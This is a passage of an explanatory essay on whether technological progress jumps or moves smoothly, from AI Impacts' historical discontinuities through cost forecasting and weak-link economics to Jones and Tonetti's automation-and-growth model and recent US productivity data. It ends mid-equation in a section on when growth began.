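Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to double in power twice, from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added 11 more doublings at once. At the old rate, those would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses fuller data, estimates about 7,000 years, and more than 3,000 even with other trend lines.

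The choice of measure matters much more. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison favors TNT, since it covers only the explosive and not the rest of the weapon, but it shows no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar. Cost per ton also doesn't capture the fact that a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

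AI Impacts attributes the jump to the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei. The chain reaction doesn't seem directly responsible, so nuclear weapons are a weaker example of Yudkowsky's threshold effect than they first appear, though his argument about self-sustaining processes doesn't depend on them. Sudden spending is another possible cause. Most physicists came to think nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP on them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests the country may have spent this much because people could already see how large the gain would be.

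The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete. They kept getting faster while their range was still too short, so when one finally crossed in 1919, the record rose by 16 years of progress at once. AI Impacts found that ships had improved in much smaller steps during the decades when liners competed for the record.

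Someone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming. The jump in speed with intercontinental missiles was also predictable, because a missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s.

The Great Eastern is the hardest of the three cases to judge. AI Impacts had no long record of ships in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with British warships, which had been growing at an accelerating rate. Its *Historic trends in ship size* fits the warships' tonnage with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in about 1869 (p = 4 in the equation dA/dt = k·A^p). On that curve, no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early, however large, so the small figure doesn't mean that the Great Eastern was an ordinary ship.

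Ships soon departed from the hyperbola anyway. It took 41 years for anyone to build a longer ship, which agrees with the jump of about 40 years that Sempere gives in *Discontinuous Progress*. Measuring a jump by how long others take to catch up is useful because it doesn't require a fitted curve, but it can only be done in hindsight.

The Great Eastern was also a commercial failure. Its owners expected $700,000 from their first American venture and took in $120,000. Engineers could build such a ship before there was enough demand for one, so a single ambitious project could go far beyond the trend. This fits Christiano's argument that jumps are more likely where few people are trying. Grace's figures fit it too. The 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, robust or not, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear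 weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that trends are smooth because people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones.

### Famous inventions without a jump

Some famous inventions produced no large jump on the measures AI Impacts chose. Penicillin didn't put US syphilis deaths ten years ahead of their trend, partly because the fastest fall began slightly before doctors used the drug widely. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier contest results, but those results covered just two years, so this was a weak test. Chess programs, with ratings from 1984 to 2018, provide a better test. They made no ten-year jump, and their most noticeable departure from trend, in 2008, was about four years.

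Other inventions changed how fast a technology improved afterwards. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year. After the discovery of a new ceramic material, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The number of books in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, but soon after the invention of the printing press it began doubling every 43 years.

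Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump may be a warning of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AI Impacts' method probably explains part of the link. The researchers started a new trend only at the third fast point, so they compared the first points of any faster phase with the old, slower rate, which made those points look like jumps.

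### Uneven progress in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for smaller advances in a much larger dataset, 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the best 1 percent of each year's products exceeded. They defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 percent since the last year with enough data as a substantial advance, and treated advances in consecutive years as one episode.

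M'Hamdi and Jeong selected 29 capabilities by hand and found that 49 of 63 episodes, or 77.8 percent, lasted a single year. They also found that in 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The results are close to what rare, random advances would produce, and very different from perfectly steady growth. A capability that improved by 30 percent every year would have one long episode, and the first year would supply a third of the gain in any three-year window. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 11 percent of the yearly observations. If each year independently had an 11 percent chance of an advance, about 89 percent of episodes would last one year. If all advances were also the same size, with no progress in between, the first year would supply about 89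 percent of the gain in windows that began with an advance. This comparison is rough because the 29 selected capabilities may have had a different rate of advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong say a full test against models of smooth progress and rare events is still needed.

Annual data can't show whether an advance took a day or eleven months. If years are missing, several years of progress can look like one step. The frontier also moves in steps partly because it is defined as the best result to date, so it stays flat until a later year beats it. A window that starts with an advance always shows a large gain in its first year.

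Most of these advances may also be too small to count as discontinuities by AI Impacts' definition. If a capability normally improves by 5 percent a year, a rise of 26 percent is a little under five years' progress, about half of what AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict which of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used four facts about the frontier's past. A second added 20 facts about the products on sale, such as how many there were and how strongly manufacturers competed. The extra data made the forecasts less accurate in 15 of 19 test years. In the 40 cases where the second model predicted a 30 to 40 percent chance of an advance, the capability advanced only 10 percent of the time. The catalogues don't include sales or the prices buyers paid, so better market data might still help.

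### Forecasting costs from past trends

Costs have been easier to forecast, at least over periods of many years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes the two rules that forecasters mostly use. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Both can hold at once. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 10.6 percent a year.

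Nagy and colleagues tested these and other rules on historical data in 2013. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came a close second, according to their summary in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Errors grew faster than linearly with the length of the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error rose in a straight line by about 2.5 percent a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using both offers little protection against a break in the trend.

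Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why errors grow. They model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, t is the year, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. A trend line fitted in the usual way treats each shock as temporary. In this model, a breakthrough that makes a product cheaper this year also lowers its expected cost in every later year. If the shocks are independent, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

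K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from errors in the estimated trend, and it matters more as the horizon lengthens.

Suppose that a product's cost has fallen by 10 percent a year for 20 years, with a K of 10 percentage points. In logarithmic terms, the typical forecast error is about 10 percent after one year, 39 percent after ten and 63 percent after 20. If the product costs $1 now, the central forecast for 20 years ahead is 12 cents, with a typical range of about 6 to 23 cents. The forecaster can be fairly sure that the cost will fall a lot, but can't say much about exactly how far.

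Farmer and Lafond tested their approach by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only earlier data. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, so they extended the model to allow for this. Several of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends, which contributed to the forecast errors, but they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They estimated, for example, that solar panels had only about a 5 percent chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

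These results are compatible with the uneven progress in electronic components. A random walk moves by a different amount each year but can still have a clear long-term direction, so total progress over 20 years may be fairly predictable even when the timing of the next advance is almost unpredictable.

Cost data have their own bias, however, because a cost record begins only once a product exists and so omits any jump made by the product's arrival. The record for nuclear electricity starts in the 1950s, long after the discovery that made it possible. Farmer and Lafond also note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less. Forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction for many products at once. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert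 forecasts and cost models for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred.

### Choosing a base rate

Large jumps are rare for a single measure chosen in advance. AI Impacts found an average of about 0.001 robust jumps of a century or more per trend per year, even in a sample of trends that looked likely to jump. At a constant rate, that is about a 1 percent chance per decade. Most of the jumps it found came after 1800, though, so the rate for modern technologies may be higher.

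A jump is much more likely in at least one of many measures than in any single one. If jumps occur at the same rate in each measure, someone following 100 measures would expect about one large jump per decade. With so many measures to choose from, it is easy to find either a jump or a smooth trend after the fact. A forecast of "discontinuous progress" in AI therefore means little unless it names the measure, such as performance on a particular test or income from AI products, and the trend it would break.

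A rate per year may also be a poor guide if research speeds up. If AI helped a field make a century's progress in a decade, that decade might contain as many jumps as a normal century. The share of progress that comes from jumps would then be a better starting point, and AI Impacts puts that share at 14 percent for large, robust jumps. A forecaster considering a level of ability well beyond today's systems would therefore start with about a one-in-seven chance that AI would reach it through such a jump, and should probably lower that estimate because of how the researchers chose their trends.

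## Why fast technical progress raises productivity slowly

Even technologies that improve very quickly tend to raise an economy's productivity slowly. Firms often have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive. Production also depends on many tasks, and those that improve slowly limit the gains from those that improve fast.

### How factories switched to electric power

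The economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the end of the 1980s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1900, almost two decades after Edison opened his first power station. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) puts it at 78 percent by 1929.

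In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of each floor, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand close to the engine, so owners built compact factories several storeys high. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else. Later they gave each small group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, use lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others.

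Productivity growth followed this reorganisation more closely than it followed the number of motors. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by nearly 50 percentage points in the two decades to about 1920 and by roughly 25 points in the next decade, yet productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s. David reported that annual manufacturing TFP growth was about 5 percentage points higher from 1919 to 1929 than in the decade before. The spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of that acceleration. This is a correlation, so part of it may reflect other improvements that came with new factories.

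Owners had good reasons to wait. An old steam-powered factory was worth running as long as it covered its operating costs, electricity was still getting cheaper, and few engineers or architects had experience with the new designs. Even a mature technology spreads slowly if owners adopt it only when they rebuild. Suppose that factories last 40 years and that a new design is 40 percent more productive. If one fortieth of factories are rebuilt each year, average productivity rises by 1 percent of its starting level each year, and the full gain takes 40 years.

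Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. AI may need less time, since companies can install software without new buildings. But they still have to change jobs, procedures and habits, which David thought was the slow part of electrification.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of output. But when the firm pays its own staff to redesign how they work, statisticians usually count only the cost, so the new procedures don't appear in measured output even though they may be as valuable as a machine.

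Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of goods a year. It moves five of them to redesigning production, so output falls to 95 units. When the five finish the redesign, they return to their old jobs and the firm produces 110 units.

| Stage | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
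| Afterwards | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent and then rises by almost 16 percent, while true productivity never falls and eventually rises by 10 percent. Official figures therefore understate growth while firms are investing in the new technology, and overstate it later. A graph of the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

To estimate how much investment the statistics miss, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson compared firms' stock-market values with the assets on their books. If firms with more computers are worth more than their measured assets can explain, the difference may reflect the value of procedures and skills that go with the computers. They calculated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level once this hidden investment was included. But share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism,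 so some of this value may not be productive capital.

As with mismeasured prices, a large error in the level of productivity doesn't by itself explain why growth slowed after 2004.

The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. A few years of slow growth could mean that firms are still preparing to use a productive new technology, or that the technology isn't very useful. Evidence on how much staff time goes into redesign and training would help distinguish between these explanations. Without it, someone who expects an AI boom can explain away almost any weak figure for several years.

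### How weak links limit output

Even once every firm uses a technology well, its effect can be modest if other essential tasks improve slowly. Economists call these tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, in which one poor component can ruin the whole product. Jones observes that computers can do enormous matrix calculations in an instant, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing.

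Economists often describe production with this equation:

Y = [α₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people and machines complete. Each α sets how important a task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, an unlimited supply of one task produces unlimited output. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the other tasks limit output no matter how much of one task is completed.

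When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the equation becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

The same arithmetic applies to a car's average speed on a journey over several stretches of road. If one stretch takes 20 percent of the travelling time and the car could cross it instantly, the journey would take 80 percent as long, and the average speed would rise by 25 percent (1/0.8 = 1.25). Improving that stretch alone could not raise the average speed any further.

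Let s be a task's share of total costs in the economy. If people and machines complete k times as much of the task and the same amount of everything else, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). When the task becomes free and unlimited, s/k falls to zero and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

| Improvement in the task | Gain in output if s = 2% | Gain in output if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|
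| 2 times | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| 10 times | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| 100 times | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 25.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, and the benefit comes only once. A gain of 25 percent spread over 20 years adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth, then nothing after that. A gain of 2 percent over the same period adds 0.1 points a year. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so by this calculation even free and perfect software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer.

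The calculation leaves out an important benefit, which is that the people and equipment that did the task can now do something else. If a task takes up 20 percent of all labour and capital, and all of it moves to other tasks where it is equally useful, the output of those tasks also rises by 25 percent. The total gain is then 56 percent. Retraining and reuse are never that easy, but the simple formula will understate the effect of AI if most displaced workers find other productive work.

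The result also depends heavily on σ. For any σ below 1, if tasks that account for a share s of costs become free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), again assuming that no resources move to other tasks.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times |
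| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

The row for one third shows roughly what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford (2026). Labour receives about two thirds of national income, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* assumes that half of that pays for cognitive work. Conversable Economist reports a similar illustration from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19 percent, a smaller gain that corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

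The last rows show why weak links don't rule out very fast growth. At a σ of 0.5, eliminating the first half of costs doubles output, while raising the share eliminated from 95 to 99 percent multiplies output by five. *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds the same pattern, with growth arriving later when tasks are more essential to one another. It treats slow automation as one of the better objections to explosive growth but considers it unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

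### Evidence that tasks are hard to replace

Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.3. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital can replace labour instead. An analysis combining many of those estimates found an average of 0.3, and two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ.

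Spending on computers provides a more direct test. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily substitute computing for other tasks, they would have bought so much of it that its share of income kept rising as it became cheaper. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of American business income during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices have therefore fallen faster than use has grown, as a σ below 1 implies.

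This is good evidence about computers as people have used them so far. It is weaker evidence about AI that can take over tasks that once required a person, because σ describes how tasks combine, not who performs them.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti used weak links to ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. At the moment when a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. Their main equation is

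growth of TFP = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Baseline growth covers people getting better at tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, baseline growth was about −0.1 percent a year, capital's average share was 0.35 and the machines' lead was 3.6 percentage points. Together these give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year, almost all of it from machines. The baseline figure is an upper limit, and the figure for the machines' lead is a lower limit.

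To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines had taken over each task. No such record exists, and they decided that research assistants would take too long to compile one, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could do in principle and had been doing since 1950 or earlier, and then estimate how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did about 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

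That rate largely determines the answer. When machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the rest, which raises their measured productivity. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent raises it by about 2.4 percent a year. The corresponding measure of labour's productivity grew by only 2.3 percent, so none of that growth is left to be explained by people getting better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. This seems reasonable, since machines are often good at things that people find hard, such as long calculations.

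They then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero, rather than the actual 42 percent, and further improvement in them would hardly have mattered. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast without new uses for them. If improvement had slowed, even more growth would have disappeared.

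The 87 percent figure is less certain than it sounds. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti found that "essentially all" TFP growth would have vanished, and they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk that February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The 87 percent figure comes from their March draft, where they still warn that the numbers may change. In that draft, lowering σ to 0.1 reduces the loss to 57 percent, and raising it to 0.5 increases the loss to 134 percent, meaning TFP would have fallen.

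Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate matters even more. The machines' minimum lead drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the method can no longer show that automation contributed much. The estimate could be that far off, because nobody has checked the dates against historical records for each task. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but this won't reveal mistakes that ChatGPT makes every time.

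### Slow acceleration or a slow explosion

The second half of the study uses these estimates to simulate the future. In the simulations, research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research. One simulation has machines improving at the same rate as they have across the whole private economy. The other has machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

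| | Record of all private business | Record of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060 |

Both simulations include the loop in which automation speeds up research, and growth accelerates in both. It accelerates very slowly in the first one because people still do some essential tasks. For 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If some tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

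The explosion in the computer-industry simulation also requires that no essential task permanently needs human labour. The date of infinite income marks roughly when the model stops being usable, as with a hyperbolic curve. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy isn't on that path now. The figures have also kept changing, and in slides from May 2026, growth in Jones's fast simulation reaches 13 percent.

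### What the critics dispute

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in a single number, which they relate to the data with a rough formula:

feedback ≈ (growth of people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

Growth eventually explodes if feedback is above 1, even with a constant population, and settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth if feedback is below 1. Feedback is about 1 with 0.5 percent for people's own improvement, 1.7 percent for automation, a σ of 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent. The full model gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

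Because the first value is so close to the threshold, small changes in the assumptions have large effects. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, feedback of 0.95 implies that growth in income per person will eventually reach 19 percent a year, after a very long transition. At 0.90 it would reach 9 percent, and at 0.80 it would reach 4 percent. Putting a σ of 0.5 into the rough formula raises feedback to 1.3, which means growth eventually explodes. Halving the automation rate lowers feedback to about 0.6. The elasticity and the automation dates therefore determine both how fast growth accelerates and whether it explodes.

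The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because he expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. Bayesian Investor thinks AI has since become much more general, so that progress at one task carries over to others. He also expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Growth would then run into other limits, such as energy.

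Bayesian Investor is right that σ matters much less if AI and robots can do every essential task. But his conclusion depends on a forecast about robots, which is more doubtful than the economics. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Fast progress on computer tasks is only indirect evidence that machines will soon do such work well. Energy, land and raw materials could also become weak links in the same equation, and σ would then determine how much they limit output.

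*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) objects that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. Dominic Coey was writing about the January draft, but most of his points apply to the March draft too. In the model, a new idea raises machines' productivity at every task by the same percentage, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. The model also treats all ideas alike, so better AI can't speed up AI research in particular. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment instead of with the human population.

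Directed research would probably speed things up, but Clancy's point applies here too. The incentive isn't new, and the historical automation rate already reflects it. Adding digital workers may change the model less than it seems, because the model already lets investment produce more machines. Digital workers would matter most if one AI system could take over many human tasks at once, which again would mean a higher automation rate. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a better model.

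Other economists have begun to build such models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, mentions a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. So the two sides agree on more of the theory than one would expect from their forecasts. They disagree mostly about how soon machines will be able to do work that hasn't been automated yet. Past automation rates are weak evidence about that if AI is more general than earlier machines.

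### The recent American record

American productivity has grown faster in recent years than it did in the 2010s. According to official preliminary figures in The Tribune (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. Growth is still below the 2.8 percent a year of the internet boom from 1995 to 2004.

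News reports often quote a much larger number. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives each quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is how much productivity would rise in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. By this measure, productivity grew by 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The quarterly figures vary a lot, and the BLS often revises them.

| Quarter | First estimate, at an annual rate | Later estimate | Growth over the previous year |
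|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | None yet | 2.1% |

The first estimates for 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and its March edition. The August edition has the first estimate for the second quarter of 2026. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports the lower figure for the end of 2025. A quarter that looks like the start of an AI boom can therefore turn out to be ordinary a few months later. Annual growth is steadier and has stayed close to 2 percent.

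In November 2026 the BLS also raised its full-year growth estimates, to 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. Both rates are good by recent standards. But growth was faster in 2024 than in 2025, even though firms used AI less in 2024 than they do now, which is not what one would expect if AI were the main cause.

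Some people already credit AI with much of the recent growth in productivity. Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts a big wave of productivity growth from generative AI. ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* cites economists who linked strong productivity growth in late 2025 to AI investment, which was raising output while hiring slowed.

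AI investment can raise output without making the users of AI more productive. Building data centres and writing software count as output immediately, even if customers never gain much from them. Output per hour also rises if few people do that work relative to its value. A lasting improvement in how firms work should eventually show up in total factor productivity (TFP), which adjusts for the extra capital.

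Much of the improvement also came too early for AI to explain it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost three years after the faster period began. The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite implies that AI had raised labour productivity by at most 0.875 percent by August 2024. If productivity had grown evenly at 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, it would have been about 3.3 percent above the old trend by then. AI could therefore explain at most about a quarter of that difference, and possibly very little of it. Its contribution since then could be larger, because its use has grown.

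The J-curve adds to the uncertainty, since firms that are reorganising around AI now would be more productive than the statistics show. Economists who have studied the question forecast that AI will add between under 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The low end would be undetectable in the national figures, while the high end would equal the whole difference in growth between the recent period and the 2010s. The recent record is consistent with a modest contribution from AI, but a contribution close to zero can't yet be ruled out.

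### Productivity and pay

Living standards can rise more slowly than productivity. The Tribune reports that real hourly compensation (pay and benefits adjusted for consumer prices) rose by 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity. Output per hour doubles in about 33 years if it grows by 2.1 percent a year, while compensation growing by 1.0 percent a year takes about 70 years to double.

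Pay can fall behind productivity because workers receive a smaller share of what they produce. Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Pay can also fall behind when the prices of things workers buy rise faster than the prices of things businesses sell. A worker's pay may then buy as much of the employer's product as before but less housing or fuel. Hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent before inflation and about 1 percent after it, so consumer prices must have risen by about 3.5 percent.

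In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income depends on the balance between two kinds of progress. When machines improve at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper and a larger share of income goes to workers. When machines take over new tasks, income moves from workers to the owners of machines. Faster automation could lower labour's share, but so could higher profits, so a fall is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

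The effects also differ between jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans. A machine that does most of a radiologist's tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car can do the whole job.

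Average compensation doesn't show how any particular household is doing. It leaves out income from shares and property, which rises when more of output goes to capital, and it leaves out better health. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to treating cancer, heart disease and dementia could matter more to people than its effect on economic growth. Several more years of healthy life would greatly improve living standards, even if output per hour kept growing at 2 percent.

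## Whether economic growth has changed pace before

American income per person has grown by a steady 2 percent a year for about 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up enormously over the past 10,000. Patel relied on the longer record when he asked whether AI might push growth to 20 percent. Whether 2 percent is the normal rate or one stretch of a longer acceleration depends on how far back the comparison goes and how reliable the early figures are.

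### How steady growth has been since 1870

Gordon's figures imply that American output per person grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year from 1870 to 2014, rising about 18-fold. If it had grown at exactly that rate every year, output per person in 1920 would have been only about 8 percent higher than it actually was, and in 1970 only about 10 percent lower. Growth varied much more from decade to decade. Output per person was no higher in 1939 than in 1929, but wartime production and the postwar boom more than made up for the lost growth.

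Growth in other countries has departed much further from 2 percent. Besiroglu, in his exchange with Clancy, points to double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, though these economies were catching up with richer ones, as Japan had done before its growth slowed.

American economic growth has also been steady only when measured per person. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, according to Roodman. If output per person grew by 1.7 percent a year throughout, growth in total output fell from about 4.6 to 2.4 percent.

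Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. If they also assume that richer societies invest more in technology, growth in the models tends to speed up or collapse. Jones has suggested that population growth produces steady growth, but American economic growth per person held up while population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. Rising research effort, which Bloom and colleagues estimate has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, may have made up for the slower population growth. The share of people doing research can't rise forever, so if this explanation is right, the steady rate could be temporary.

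### When the Industrial Revolution began

Historians once dated the start of economic growth to the Industrial Revolution, around 1800. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during that period. Slower growth during the revolution implies that Britain was richer before it, and so had done more of its growing earlier. For example, if output per person was 100 in 1830 and had grown by 1 percent a year since 1760, it started at about 50. If it had grown by only 0.5 percent a year, it started at about 70.

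Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for that earlier growth in English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. They used the wages of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. Their population figures come from village and manor records before 1540 and from an established series after that.

Their method uses the fact that land was scarce. When the population grew, each worker had less land to work with, so wages fell unless productivity rose. In its simplest form, their equation is

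w = φ + a − α·l

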